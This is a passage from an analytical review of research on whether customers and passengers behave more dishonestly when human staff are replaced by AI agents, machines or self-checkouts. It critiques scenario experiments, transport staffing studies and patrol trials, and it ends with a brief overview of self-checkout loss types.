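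Another 303 people imagined leaving a shop and noticing they had paid only $1.69 for a $16.90 item. Their stated likelihood of reporting the error averaged 5.60 with a human cashier, 5.03 with an AI checkout and 4.48 with an ordinary self-checkout. All three differences were significant. The AI checkout therefore scored higher than the ordinary machine, the reverse of Biener and Waeber's real-money result for chatbots and online forms. The 303 participants had only a generic description of the AI, so it's hard to know what they pictured.

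Participants thought the shop was equally likely to discover the error in all three cases, so the perceived chance of discovery doesn't explain the results. They expected to feel guiltier about staying silent with the cashier than with either machine. But expected guilt was not significantly higher with the AI than with the self-checkout (5.10 against 4.83), so it can't explain the difference between those two.

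Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, reached a similar conclusion from four studies of AI and robots. They also tested whether seeing machines as less warm, less competent or worse at detecting misconduct explained the effect, and found that none of these did.

### A padded luggage claim

*Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive misconduct, such as keeping quiet about a billing error, from active misconduct, such as using an expired coupon. People generally see active misconduct as worse. Lying about a worn coat is active, so results about unreported errors may not apply to it.

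Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026), in *No one is watching*, began with an active case. Sam has lost luggage worth £500, and the airline doesn't ask for proof. A friend says he once claimed double what he had lost and got it. The researchers asked 94 people in Britain how much they thought Sam would claim. The average answer was £726 if a human employee handled the claim and £807 if an AI did.

People expected Sam to pad his claim by £226 with a person and £307 with an AI. The £81 difference is very uncertain, because the reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about £3 to £160. The question also asked about Sam's behaviour. People may describe someone else's behaviour more candidly than their own, but they don't necessarily predict it well. In the Zurich coin-toss study, guesses about other people's behaviour exaggerated the gap between a person and a machine.

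*Understanding the impact of technology interaction on dysfunctional consumer behavior*, an earlier conference paper by Rohden and Espartel (2025), describes the same 94 people and a follow-up with 178 others. In the follow-up, people expected Sam to claim €983 from an AI and €934 from a person. They gave €759 and €691 as the amounts for themselves. Neither difference was significant. The researchers adjusted for how dehumanising people found the service, which could hide part of an AI effect, but the unadjusted differences are also well within what chance could produce.

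The 2026 article includes the first experiment but not the follow-up, which makes the evidence on padded claims look stronger than it is. Both differences in the follow-up are in the same direction as the first result, so the follow-up doesn't refute it. The most Sam could claim also differs between the two accounts, at £1,500 in the article and €1,000 in the conference paper.

### An accidental discount

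In the article's next experiment, 128 people imagined buying a £1,000 laptop with a 10% coupon. The agent in the shop's chat window mistakenly gave them 30% off, an extra £200. Willingness to keep the money averaged 5.41 out of 7 when the agent was a chatbot and 4.74 when it was a human employee called Alex. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the chatbot group would be more willing to keep the money about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the type of agent made no difference.

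The agents also behaved differently in the two stories. Alex "responded personally" and apologised for the inconvenience, while the chatbot followed "its automated protocol". Some participants may have been more honest with Alex because he was nicer, and a store could make its AI agent equally polite. A 2024 study by Li and colleagues partly avoids this problem by varying whether customers learn that the agent is an AI. Sun and colleagues report that customers in that study misbehaved more when they learned this.

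Espartel and colleagues also measured perceived social judgment, or how much participants would worry that the agent might think badly of them. It was 0.65 points lower with the chatbot. People who worried less were also more willing to keep the money.

The researchers conclude that social judgment fully accounts for the AI effect, but in their figures it accounts for 0.35 points of the 0.67-point difference and leaves 0.31 unexplained. That remainder wasn't statistically significant, but a sample of 128 is too small to show that it is zero. The link between worry and honesty is also only a correlation. Someone who has already decided to keep £200 may play down how much Alex's opinion matters.

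### A shop that audits its discounts

Prediction 6 is that the difference between human and AI staff should shrink if customers know that the shop is likely to catch them. Espartel and colleagues tested this by telling 241 people either that the shop didn't audit its discounts or that it audited them weekly and would detect any mistake. Participants mostly believed what they read, but the difference between Alex and the chatbot was almost the same with and without the audit.

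The researchers then considered moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's idea of who they are. The effect that ran through social judgment was strongest among people with a weak moral identity who had read that there was no audit. It was weaker among people who had a strong moral identity or had read that there was an audit. This makes sense, because either principles or fear of an audit can be enough to keep someone honest. But reliably detecting a three-way pattern like this takes a much larger sample than a simple comparison does, and its 95% interval, −0.58 to −0.01, only just excluded zero.

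The experiment is a weak test of prediction 6 because the story mentions no punishment. The shop made the mistake, and a customer who kept quiet could say he hadn't noticed. At worst, he would probably have to return the £200. In the decision rule, the audit raised detectability but left the expected penalty, F, close to zero.

The reported results also contain an error: both standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) are impossibly large for the article's stated scale of 1 to 7. Willingness to keep the money averaged 6.56 with the chatbot and 5.87 with Alex, with standard deviations of 2.53 and 2.44. An average of 6.56 allows a standard deviation of at most about 1.57, which would require 93% of people to answer 7 and everyone else to answer 1. For an average of 5.87, the limit is about 2.35.

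The averages and standard deviations fit the reported significance test, so a misprint is unlikely. Perhaps participants answered on a longer scale than the article states. Until someone corrects or explains the figures, the difference of 0.69 can't be compared with differences found in other experiments.

### A reminder of being judged

A store might try to restore the lost restraint by reminding customers that others could judge them. To test this, Espartel and colleagues asked 196 people to write about either a typical day or a time when they worried about someone's opinion of them. Everyone then read the laptop story.

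The reminder didn't make people feel more judged by the chatbot. Perceived judgment averaged 1.41 with the reminder and 1.65 without it. The researchers infer that people don't believe an AI can judge them and that reminders can't change this. But the reminder didn't increase perceived judgment by Alex either (3.07 with it and 3.16 without), so the writing task may have been too weak. The experiment shows more clearly than the others that people expect less judgment from a chatbot. But they weren't very worried about judgment even with Alex, whose averages were below the scale's midpoint of 4.

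Willingness to keep the money averaged 4.94 with the chatbot and 4.46 with Alex, a difference that was not quite significant. When participants had to choose between keeping the money and reporting the mistake, their choices did not differ significantly between the two agents. The researchers designed this experiment to detect an effect of the reminder, so it may have been too small to detect an effect of the agent. Still, it was the only experiment in the article that required participants to choose.

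### Small effects and borderline results

The table lists the comparisons between a person and an AI. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of agent had no effect. It is unrelated to the p in the decision rule, which stands for detectability.

| Source | Imagined situation | People | Extra misconduct with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
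| Giroux and colleagues | Restaurant bill too low | 128 | 0.88 points | 0.032 |
| Giroux and colleagues | Shop item too cheap | 303, including self-checkout group | 0.57 points | 0.023 |
| Espartel and colleagues | Sam's luggage claim | 94 | £81 | 0.042 |
| Rohden and Espartel | Sam's claim, follow-up | 178 | €50 | 0.868 |
| Rohden and Espartel | Own claim, follow-up | Same 178 | €68 | 0.797 |
| Espartel and colleagues | Laptop discount | 128 | 0.67 points | 0.048 |
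| Espartel and colleagues | Laptop discount, audit varied | 241 | 0.69, scale unclear | 0.034 |
| Espartel and colleagues | Laptop discount after writing task | 196 | 0.48 points | 0.070 |

Every difference points towards more misconduct with AI, which is some evidence that the effect is real. But all five significant p-values lie between 0.02 and 0.05, which is odd. Researchers usually aim for samples large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With such samples, nearly three-quarters of significant results should have p-values below 0.01, and all five would be above 0.01 only about once in 800 times.

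A more likely explanation is that the effect is small and the samples were too small to detect it reliably. Some experiments would then fail to detect it, as the luggage follow-up did, and those that succeeded would tend to exaggerate it, so the true differences are probably smaller than the published ones.

The scenario also matters a great deal. People in the restaurant and shop experiments leaned towards honesty even with an AI, while those in the first laptop experiment leaned towards keeping the money even with Alex. A store therefore can't use these averages to predict how many of its customers will cheat.

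It is also unclear whether better AI has changed user misconduct. Giroux and colleagues published their experiments before ChatGPT existed, and the differences in the laptop experiments are roughly similar to theirs. But participants who read one sentence about an "AI-powered chatbot" are reacting to their idea of AI, since they can't test how well the chatbot understands them or whether it would detect an implausible story.

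### Guilt, judgment and excuses

The table lists the reasons the researchers propose for why people might behave worse with an AI, alongside the evidence from comparisons with human staff.

| Explanation | What a customer might think | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated guilt | I would feel bad about this | Lower with AI in the studies by Giroux and colleagues and Kim and colleagues |
| Social judgment | They will think badly of me | Lower with AI in all three laptop experiments |
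| Moral disengagement | It's the company's own fault | Effect not significant in the audit experiment |
| Entitlement | I deserve this | No significant effect of AI in the luggage follow-up or two laptop experiments |

Entitlement has the least support. Rohden and Espartel expected AI to make people feel more entitled, but they found no significant increase. In the first laptop experiment, people scored slightly lower on entitlement with the chatbot than with Alex.

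Moral disengagement means persuading yourself that the usual moral rules don't apply. Espartel and colleagues go too far in saying they ruled it out as an explanation. In the audit experiment, the estimated effect was 0.12 through moral disengagement (95% interval −0.06 to 0.29) and 0.16 through social judgment (0.06 to 0.28). The evidence for social judgment is better, but the two estimates are too close to show that only social judgment matters.

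It is harder to separate guilt from social judgment. The abstract of the 2026 article lists guilt among the explanations its results count against, but none of the article's questionnaires measured guilt. Giroux and colleagues measured guilt but not social judgment. The two may also be parts of one process, since feeling judged can make people feel guilty, as Espartel and colleagues themselves suggest. Their social judgment questions measure something very close to worry about losing face, in the ordinary sense of looking bad in front of someone.

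In the laptop story, Alex would probably never learn that the customer had noticed the mistake, so fear of his disapproval is a slightly odd reason to report it. The customer might worry that Alex will get into trouble over the missing £200. In Zurich, by contrast, the person on the phone heard every claim and had no obvious stake in the result. Concern for an employee and fear of the employee's disapproval could therefore both matter, in different situations. An experiment could separate them by varying whether Alex is held responsible for the loss and whether he finds out what the customer did.

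How to discourage false returns at the refund desk depends on which motive is stronger. If customers mainly fear being judged, they need to believe that someone will see what they say. If they mainly want to avoid harming an employee, telling them who bears the cost of false returns might help.

### Customers with a grievance

All the comparisons so far assume staff treated the customer reasonably well. A 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, set in restaurants and hotels, varied whether the service included or excluded the customer. Sun and colleagues report that included customers misbehaved more towards AI agents than towards human staff, as in the other studies, but excluded customers misbehaved more towards human staff.

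One possible reason is that people take exclusion by a person more personally than exclusion by an AI. Sun and colleagues cite research in which discrimination by an algorithm made people less angry than discrimination by a human. If the same is true at service desks, replacing a hostile clerk with an AI agent could reduce misconduct, even though replacing a pleasant one would increase it.

People can still retaliate against an AI agent that treats them unfairly. Sun and colleagues asked 196 people in China how willing they would be to take advantage of a restaurant's AI agent that had undercharged for a meal. Willingness averaged 3.46 out of 7 among those who had first imagined the restaurant's AI discriminating against them, and 2.28 among the others. When the scenario involved actively taking advantage, by using an expired coupon at a shopping centre, the averages were 3.21 and 1.71.

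These differences of 1.2 and 1.5 points are larger than any difference between a person and an AI on a 7-point scale in the earlier table. How an AI agent treats customers may therefore matter more than whether it is an AI. But the groups differed in more than the discrimination, because only the discrimination group read an extra passage and answered questions about their anger before the main question. This may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. The experiments also had no human clerk for comparison.

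### Making the AI seem more human

People might restrain themselves more with machines that seem more like people, and Kim and colleagues found that humanlike features reduced misconduct. In a third experiment by Giroux and colleagues, 147 people read about an AI checkout, and those who thought of AI in general as more humanlike were more willing to report an error. This relationship explained less than 5% of the variation in their answers. It was also a correlation, so it doesn't show that changing how people see an AI would make them more honest.

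The role that a company gives its AI may also matter. Lei and colleagues compared AI agents presented as servants with agents presented as partners. Sun and colleagues report that customers behaved worse towards the servants, which Lei and colleagues attribute to moral disengagement. This is compatible with the laptop experiments, since a servant role could make it easier for customers to excuse their behaviour even if replacing a person with an AI doesn't.

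Experiments with real money are less encouraging. Students in Zurich were hardly more honest with the recorded human voice than with the form, and signs of agency in Biener and Waeber's chatbots didn't increase honesty either. The recording may have sounded human without seeming to have a mind, whereas people reading a scenario can imagine a humanlike AI as being as thoughtful as they like. The money experiments deserve more weight because participants could earn money by lying, although neither experiment used a current AI agent.

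Humanlike manners may not help either. Sun and colleagues describe a study of polite service robots in which people who see themselves as independent were more willing to misbehave than people who define themselves through their relationships. If customers punish human staff more than AI agents for excluding them, an AI agent that seems human might attract some of the same retaliation when it refuses a refund.

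## Public transport before and after staff were removed

Transport companies began removing conductors and ticket clerks decades before AI could replace them, and some counted the slashed seats, unpaid fares and robberies that followed. Unlike the scenario experiments, these figures measure what people actually did. But companies seldom change staffing alone, and they often buy new vehicles and change the ticketing at the same time, which makes the effect of removing conductors harder to isolate.

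### Damage on Manchester buses

The 1976 Home Office study by Mayhew and colleagues includes co-author A. Sturman's survey of 99 double-decker buses in Manchester. Forty-eight had a driver but no conductor, and the driver could see the upper deck only in a mirror. Another 22 had a conductor on about 80% of their journeys, and the remaining 29 were older models with a regular conductor.

One observer spent five evenings in the garages and scored the holes, tears, scratches and writing around each seat from 1 to 3 by size. Sturman then left out the scratches because they didn't follow the same pattern as the other damage and passengers with baskets or umbrellas might have made them by accident. The table shows the average score per seat.

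| Type of bus | Buses | Lower deck | Upper deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 48 | 0.22 | 5.12 |
| Conductor on about 80% of journeys | 22 | 0.12 | 2.47 |
| Conductor, front entrance | 12 | 0.23 | 2.70 |
| Conductor, rear entrance | 17 | 0.37 | 1.97 |

Driver-only buses had about twice as much damage on their upper decks as other buses, even though the driver-only buses were the newest and had had the least time to be damaged. The company had already replaced some seats on twelve of the driver-only buses with hard plastic ones, which it fitted only where vandalism was common.

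The conductor's absence seems to have mattered mainly upstairs, where the driver couldn't take over. If driver-only buses had more damage because they ran through rougher areas, their lower decks should have had more damage too, but their lower-deck score was unremarkable. Sturman saw no reason to think these buses served rougher areas, but gives no figures for the routes.

On every type of bus, the worst damage was on the back seat of the upper deck, the only place where no other passenger could see what was happening. Upper-deck damage was lowest on rear-entrance buses, where the stairs were at the back and a conductor could surprise anyone sitting there. Damage on these buses also seemed to be further forward, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

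Sturman also checked where passengers sat on 47 driver-only journeys. Children under 16 made up an estimated 21% of passengers upstairs, 14% downstairs, and nearly half of those on the back seat. The share of children was one and a half times as high upstairs as downstairs, but the damage was 23 times as high, so seating habits can explain only a little of the difference in damage. Some of the children probably chose the back seat because nobody could see them there, which is a form of self-selection.

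Vandalism cost Greater Manchester Transport about £150,000 a year. Driver-only buses saved a conductor's wages, but the study suggests that they might be cheaper overall only if the company left most of the damage unrepaired or fitted tougher seats. Conductors were there to deal with fares, but the job took them upstairs now and then, which helped protect the upper deck. An AI agent that sold tickets perfectly from a panel by the door would leave the upper deck as exposed to vandalism as it was on a driver-only bus.

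### The Dutch bring supervision back

Dutch transport companies withdrew their conductors in 1963 to save money, which left drivers to sell and check tickets. In 1966 the companies introduced machines on which passengers stamped their own tickets, and new trams had several doors, so passengers could board without passing the driver. Van Andel (1988), in *Crime prevention that works*, attributes the growth of fare-dodging and vandalism largely to this loss of supervision. He gives no figures from before 1963, so his evaluation measures what happened when supervision returned two decades later.

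Late in 1984 the government paid the transport companies of Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague to hire about 1,200 young people as safety, information and control officers on trams and metros. The recruits, half of whom had been unemployed, received two or three months' training. Instead of hiring officers for the buses, the companies made every passenger board at the front and show the driver a ticket, and they took the stamping machines out of use.

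The companies counted passengers without valid tickets before and after these changes.

| Service | New arrangement | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam trams | Random checks, fines | 17.7% | 9.0% | 49% |
| Amsterdam metro | Random checks, fines | 23.5% | 6.5% | 72% |
| Rotterdam trams | Random checks, fines | 5.8% | 3.7% | 36% |
| Rotterdam metro | Officers posted at stations | 4.0% | 2.6% | 35% |
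| The Hague trams | Officers on particular trams, no fines | 13.7% | 9.5% | 31% |
| Amsterdam buses | Everyone passes the driver | 9.2% | 1.7% | 82% |
| Rotterdam buses | Everyone passes the driver | 3.8% | 1.3% | 66% |
| The Hague buses | Everyone passes the driver | 14.1% | 2.4% | 83% |

Fare-dodging fell most in the weekday rush hours, when most of the officers were at work, and stayed higher late at night and at weekends. This pattern is fairly good evidence that the officers caused at least part of the fall, because a general change in Dutch attitudes wouldn't have followed their working hours. Publicity probably helped too, since most of the improvement in Amsterdam came in the first year.

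In The Hague, fare-dodging on trams fell at first and then levelled off at 9.5%. Officers could only tell a passenger to buy a ticket or get off. Under the decision rule, this removes the gain from dodging but adds no penalty, so a passenger dodges when (1 − p) × fare is greater than m. Officers travelled in pairs for the whole route and could never cover more than 20% of the trams. A passenger who paid only when asked would therefore have avoided at least 80% of his fares on average. He could avoid more by looking through the window for officers and waiting for the next tram if he saw them.

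Van Andel attributes The Hague's weaker result to the lack of fines and the visibility of the officers. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them separately, and The Hague also had far fewer officers than Amsterdam (230 against 535). Rotterdam's officers could impose fines, yet fare-dodging on its trams fell by only a slightly larger proportion than in The Hague. However, Rotterdam already had many inspectors and fewer fare-dodgers to deter.

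Fare evasion fell most on the buses. A driver who sees every ticket is almost certain to catch anyone without one, whereas an officer on a random tram checks only a few passengers. This part of a driver's work looks quite easy to automate, since a gate or an AI agent could also check every ticket. It isn't clear from the bus figures how much of the improvement came from passengers having to walk past a human driver when they had no ticket.

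The bus procedure also cost less than the officers. It cost 6.1 million guilders a year and recovered 3.6 million in fares. It also slowed boarding, which forced companies to run extra buses on some routes. The officers cost 49 million and recovered or saved 14.5 to 16.5 million, though the government also saved about 21 million in unemployment benefits.

### Attacks, graffiti and broken windows

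Fares were only part of the officers' job. In a November 1985 survey, 11% of Dutch passengers said they had seen someone attacked or harassed on public transport in the previous three months, and 5% said it had happened to them. By September 1986 these figures had fallen to 3% and 2%.

By the time of the first survey, Amsterdam had already changed its boarding procedure and some companies had all their officers in place on parts of the network, so the full improvement may have been larger than the difference between the two surveys. One survey covered the months up to November and the other covered the summer, which could have affected the answers in either direction.

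Amsterdam directly compared vandalism on two nearly identical tram lines. Over three weeks, officers were present on one line 29% of the time and never boarded trams on the other. Cleaners took about 15% longer to clean the trams on the line without officers. This is useful evidence, but the comparison was so small that unruly students from one school could have produced the same difference.

In Rotterdam, officers stayed at the metro stations throughout their shifts. Graffiti inside the stations fell by about 30%, while graffiti on the outside walls hardly changed. Vandals also broke fewer windows in the stations, but the number of windows that needed replacing at tram and bus shelters in the street doubled over the same period.

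This could be displacement, as with the British steering locks, because the shelters had the same target but no officers. But van Andel doesn't say how many windows were involved, so the total could have gone up or down. There is also no figure for shelters in a city without officers, where breakages might also have doubled.

The whole evaluation has the same gap, because all three cities changed their systems and none served as an untreated comparison. If violence was falling across the Netherlands in 1986, that fall would look like an effect of the officers. Other changes could also have affected vandalism. Local authorities were running their own campaigns, and Amsterdam had replaced padded seats with hard ones that were difficult to slash. Repair costs showed no consistent trend. The fare figures are more convincing than the vandalism figures because the companies counted them directly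 and they followed the officers' working hours.

The differences between the cities also suggest that the best way to use staff depends on the problem. Unpredictable checks worked well against fare-dodging, but passengers noticed greater safety mainly where officers stayed for a long time, on the trams in The Hague and in Rotterdam's metro stations. An AI system can make unpredictable checks cheaply, but it has no equivalent of an officer who stays on the tram.

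### Staffed kiosks on the London Underground

London Underground tried something similar at six stations in south London between Clapham North and Tooting Broadway. It doubled the number of cameras, installed passenger alarms and built a continuously staffed kiosk at each station, usually in the ticket hall (Webb and Laycock, 1992, *Reducing Crime on the London Underground*). The system was fully working by November 1988. Six stations in north London served as a comparison.

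| Robberies | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six stations with kiosks | 52 | 8 | 35 |
| Six comparison stations | 97 | 43 | 41 |
| Whole Underground | 1,128 | 746 | 656 |

Robberies at the kiosk stations fell by 85% in a year. If they had fallen only as fast as at the comparison stations, there would have been about 23 in 1989, so the kiosks seem to have prevented quite a few. Robberies at nearby stations fell about as much as on the rest of the network, which suggests that the kiosks did not displace robberies to them. By 1990, however, the kiosk stations had lost their advantage, with robberies 33% below their 1988 level, compared with 42% on the Underground as a whole.

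Webb and Laycock think the most likely explanation is that robbers learned the kiosks didn't increase their chance of arrest. Staff could watch a robbery on a screen, but the police had to make the arrest, and the recordings were often too poor to identify anyone. Fare-dodgers in The Hague seem to have learned much the same thing. In both places, having staff around worked for a while, then became less effective once offenders learned what the staff couldn't do.

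Staffing alone doesn't easily explain the fall in robberies across the whole network. The number of passenger-service staff per million journeys dropped from 17.6 in March 1987 to 14.4 in March 1989, and robberies rose from 685 in 1986 to 1,128 in 1988, as routine activity theory would predict. But robberies fell suddenly at the end of 1988, while the staffing ratio was still low. The ratio didn't recover to 17.1 until March 1990.

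A plausible cause of the sudden fall is newspaper coverage of the Guardian Angels, an American volunteer group that had announced plans to patrol the Underground. Their patrols began only in May 1989 and had no visible effect on robbery. If Webb and Laycock are right, the expectation of being watched reduced robbery for at least a few months, and better staffing may then have kept it down. This fits Elffers's view that guardians deter offenders by influencing what they believe.

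Another project failed at Oxford Circus, a central London station with six platforms and fourteen escalators. London Underground built four information booths but staffed only one at a time. In the first year, robberies rose from 23 to 30 and thefts from 380 to 407. An employee on one level of the station was unlikely to deter a pickpocket in a tunnel on another.

### Randomised patrols

The most rigorous evidence comes from trials that randomly assigned patrols to stations, which avoids the problem of comparison cities. In *‘Lowering the threshold of effective deterrence’*, Ariel, Bland and Sutherland (2017) assigned extra patrols to 21 of 41 stations in south-west England. The guards wore uniforms but had no weapons and no power of arrest. For six months, they tried to visit the spots with the most recorded crime, such as particular platforms and bicycle sheds, as often as possible.

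The extra patrols added little guard presence. Tracking devices recorded 2,834 visits to the treated stations and 1,415 to the others. Guards were told to stay for fifteen minutes, but the average visit lasted about four. Recorded patrol time averaged roughly three minutes per station per day with extra patrols and just under two without them.

The measured effect depends on whose reports are counted. For crimes reported by victims or witnesses, the abstract gives a significant 16% reduction across whole stations, but the detailed estimates imply a reduction of about 9%, which is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.066). There was almost no difference at the spots guards were ordered to visit. In the rest of the station, victims reported about 21% fewer crimes (p = 0.001).

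These reductions are relative to the stations without extra patrols. Reports from victims rose in both groups, from an average of 48 to 51 with extra patrols and from 26 to 37 without them. The patrolled stations started with nearly twice as many reports, despite the random assignment, and a few very busy stations could have strongly influenced the result. The statistical model also assumes that crime counts vary less than they often do, which tends to make p-values too small. The trial still gives some evidence that guards deter crime, but weaker evidence than its abstract suggests.

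By contrast, crimes that the police themselves detected, such as drug possession and ticket fraud, increased with extra patrols. The target spots had about two per station with the patrols and one without. The abstract gives this as a 49% increase, although it is close to a doubling. Ariel and colleagues interpret the increase as a success, because guards were there to notice offences and report them.

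The guards' own logs show the same pattern more strongly. Per ten million passengers, they recorded 3.5 assaults on passengers at patrolled stations and 1.3 at the others, and nearly four times as many thefts at patrolled stations. On their own, these logs could mislead a reader into thinking that the guards caused crime.

When a company removes staff, its recorded incidents may fall because nobody is there to write them down. Steen, Graham and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,904 adults in Britain for *Personal Safety on Public Transport* and found that, for most kinds of bad experience, fewer than one in seven passengers had reported the latest one to the police, staff or the operator. Those who did were more likely to tell staff than police. If an AI agent replaces those staff, a drop in complaints could mean fewer incidents or just fewer reports, so the company should survey passengers to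 find out which.

*Private security for curbing unwanted sexual behaviours in train stations* (Ariel, Langton and colleagues, 2025) describes a later trial that assigned 51 stations either to normal security or to extra staff who approached possible victims and tried to prevent harassment. Reports of sexual harassment and of violence both fell significantly. Having staff talk to victims would normally lead to more reports, which makes the reduction more believable. The number of other incidents didn't change, and the teams had little time left to deal with them.

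*Testing hot-spots police patrols against no-treatment controls* (2020) describes a trial in which police officers patrolled 57 London Underground platforms for fifteen minutes at a time. These platforms had never had patrols before, and the researchers, Ariel, Sherman and Newton, compared them with 58 others. Calls to the police fell by 21%, and 97% of that reduction occurred while no officers were on the platform. However, recorded crime fell significantly in only one of the four time periods examined, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of evaluated programmes.

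According to CrimeSolutions, police patrols at London bus stops increased victim-reported crime 50 to 150 metres away, compared with the areas around other stops, but made no significant difference at the stops themselves. Officers followed a rigid plan and arrived by bus, and PERU, the research unit of one of the study's two authors, blames the increase on this predictability. Patrols on buses have done better. *Reducing Crime on London Buses* reports that both the number of crimes and the harm they caused fell significantly in a trial covering 556 high-crime stretches of bus route.

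Police officers can arrest people, so these trials are weaker evidence about conductors and clerks than the trials with security guards. The police trials still suggest that people can behave better when they are unsure where a guardian is, as long as they don't work out the timetable. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be checks that customers know about but can't predict.

### Violence against the staff themselves

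Prediction 2 was that attacks on staff fall when staff leave. In January 1989 a member of Parliament asked how the spread of one-person buses had affected vandalism and violence. The minister, Michael Portillo, replied that there was probably "no simple correlation" with the type of vehicle, but that recent research on assaults on crews indicated less risk of violence on one-person buses. In Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, he doesn't name the research or say how the researchers measured risk.

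Removing conductors can reduce the number of assaults per journey without reducing the number per worker. Suppose that each crew member suffers two assaults per 100,000 journeys (an invented figure). A bus with a driver and a conductor then has four assaults per 100,000 journeys, and a driver-only bus has two. If the risk per worker also fell, something else must have changed, such as the number of arguments about fares. Conductors probably provoke more disputes than drivers because they have to walk up to passengers and ask for money.

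The minister's answer is consistent with the Manchester study, because a bus without a conductor can have both fewer assaults on its crew and more slashed seats. Supporters of driver-only buses could cite the assault figures, and opponents the vandalism figures.

Adding staff doesn't seem to cause a marked rise in assaults on them. Dutch tram drivers noticed no change in passengers' aggression towards them after the officers arrived, though the drivers felt less lonely. In the trial in south-west England, assaults on staff were only slightly more common at the patrolled stations, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

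Automation has not made the remaining jobs safe. RMT (2025), the main British rail union, reported that the rate of offences against rail workers rose by nearly 13% in the year to August 2025. The union was campaigning against cuts to the railway police at the time, and the figure doesn't separate stations that had lost staff from those that hadn't. The rise is consistent with the worry that passengers take out their anger on whichever employees are left.

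### Closed ticket offices

London Underground closed the ticket offices at 260 stations in the mid-2010s and planned to move their staff into the ticket halls to help passengers. London TravelWatch's *Review of ticket office closures on the London Underground* (2016) examined whether this happened.

In an open survey, 45% of respondents felt less safe in ticket halls than a year earlier and 6% felt safer. In a survey of an existing panel of Londoners, the figures were 17% and 8%. People with a complaint are more likely to answer an open survey, so the panel is the better guide, although its members had also volunteered to discuss London issues. Part of the problem was that staff now wore navy blue, which made them hard to spot in a crowd.

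The review contains no figures on crime before and after the closures, but it describes one new opportunity for misconduct. At small stations with a single employee, that person sometimes had to leave the ticket gates open while checking the station or helping someone onto a train. The share of time that gates stood open rose by one percentage point across the network and by three at small local stations. When researchers posing as passengers found a station with no visible staff, the gates were always open.

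So the automatic gates worked only while somebody was there to help people they trapped or refused. The same is probably true of AI agents. A company that wants an AI agent to refuse suspicious refund requests needs someone to handle mistaken refusals, and if that person is busy, it is tempting to approve every request.

Closing ticket offices on the national railway would have provided much better evidence, but the London Assembly (2023) recorded on 31 October 2023 that the government had dropped the plan to do so.

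### Fear of crime and recorded crime

Changes in how safe passengers feel often don't match changes in their actual risk. In the Netherlands, the share of passengers who had seen an attack fell by almost three-quarters, but the share who sometimes felt unsafe fell only from 27% to 24%. At the London stations with staffed kiosks, robberies dropped by 85%, but the average safety rating didn't change. The London survey took place only a few months after the kiosks opened, and 40% of local passengers hadn't noticed them.

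The places people fear are not always the places where they have had trouble. Steen and colleagues found that 60% of adults felt at least fairly safe on a bus after dark, while 41% did at a bus stop or station. Yet passengers were much more likely to have encountered anti-social behaviour on vehicles than at stops and stations, partly because they spend more time on vehicles. The figures therefore don't prove that an hour at a bus stop is safer than an hour on a bus.

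Soroptimist International's *UK Railway Station Survey Report* (2026) found that 30% of the stations its volunteers visited never had staff and only 10% always had staff when passengers were present. Women in Transport's *The last train home*, an account of the same survey of 373 stations, concludes that visible staffing has got worse. This matters to passengers who feel afraid, but a survey of staffing levels doesn't show whether unstaffed stations have more crime.

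Comparing crime at staffed and unstaffed stations would also be inconclusive, because operators put staff where there are crowds, and crowds attract thieves. The criminologist Andrew Newton tried to allow for this with a statistical model of 5,063 pickpocketing offences on London's transport network. He told the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Security on the railway* (2014) inquiry that there was less pickpocketing where there were more staff and shops. He stressed that staffing mattered only in combination with crowding, distraction and station layout. This may be why the booths at Oxford Circus achieved so little.

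National crime figures are even harder to interpret. The Independent reported that the railway police recorded 5% more crime and 7% more violence in the year to June 2025. Staffing might have contributed, but so might passenger numbers, changes in reporting or wider social problems. Community of Metros' *Combatting Crime and Disorder on Metro Networks* notes that metros lost both staff and passengers after the pandemic began, including many bystanders who might have stepped in. When a station loses staff and passengers in the same year, researchers can't tell which group had been keeping order.

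### Driverless trains

No one appears to have published crime figures from before and after a metro line went driverless, though driverless metros might seem the closest parallel to an AI service agent because a computer does a job that a person used to do. Recent research is mostly about what passengers want. For example, *Passenger requirements and behaviour in metro systems* (Haferl, 2025) reports a survey of 899 passengers on automation and other aspects of metro travel.

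There is reason to expect that removing metro drivers has only a small effect on misconduct, because a driver sits behind a closed door at the front and can't supervise the carriages while driving. Guards, by contrast, walk through the train. Railway Technology, a trade publication, argues that they deter assaults and harassment because the police can't easily reach a train between stations.

A train operator that automates the driving but keeps an employee among the passengers may lose very little protection, and could even gain some if the former driver now walks through the train. An operator that keeps the driver in his cab but replaces the guard with a ticket app has removed the person passengers were likely to meet. The same distinction applies to buses and trams. Driverless taxis are different because passengers may have the whole vehicle to themselves.

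## Theft and error at self-checkouts

At a self-checkout, customers do the cashier's job. They scan each item and put it in a bagging area, which may weigh it to confirm that it matches the scan. They select loose fruit and vegetables from a menu on the screen, and then they pay. An attendant watches several machines, sorts out errors and checks the ages of people buying alcohol. Unlike bus passengers, who didn't have to take over the conductor's work when he left, shoppers can cost the business money through mistakes as well as theft.

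Most figures on these losses come from ECR Retail Loss, a research group of retailers and manufacturers. *Rehumanising the Self-Checkout Experience* (Doruff, Gamman and colleagues, 2024) lists the group's funders, which include the self-checkout maker NCR and companies that sell security equipment. Some funders would presumably prefer low estimates and others high ones.

### How goods leave unpaid

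In the simplest case, a shopper bags an item without scanning it. An item can also register as something cheaper, for instance when a shopper weighs grapes and selects carrots, or sticks a cheap product's barcode on an expensive one. In a "walkaway", the shopper scans everything but leaves without paying. Some people do this on purpose, while others try to pay and leave after the payment has failed. The trade magazine Convenience Store describes the second kind as a growing concern as contactless limits rise.

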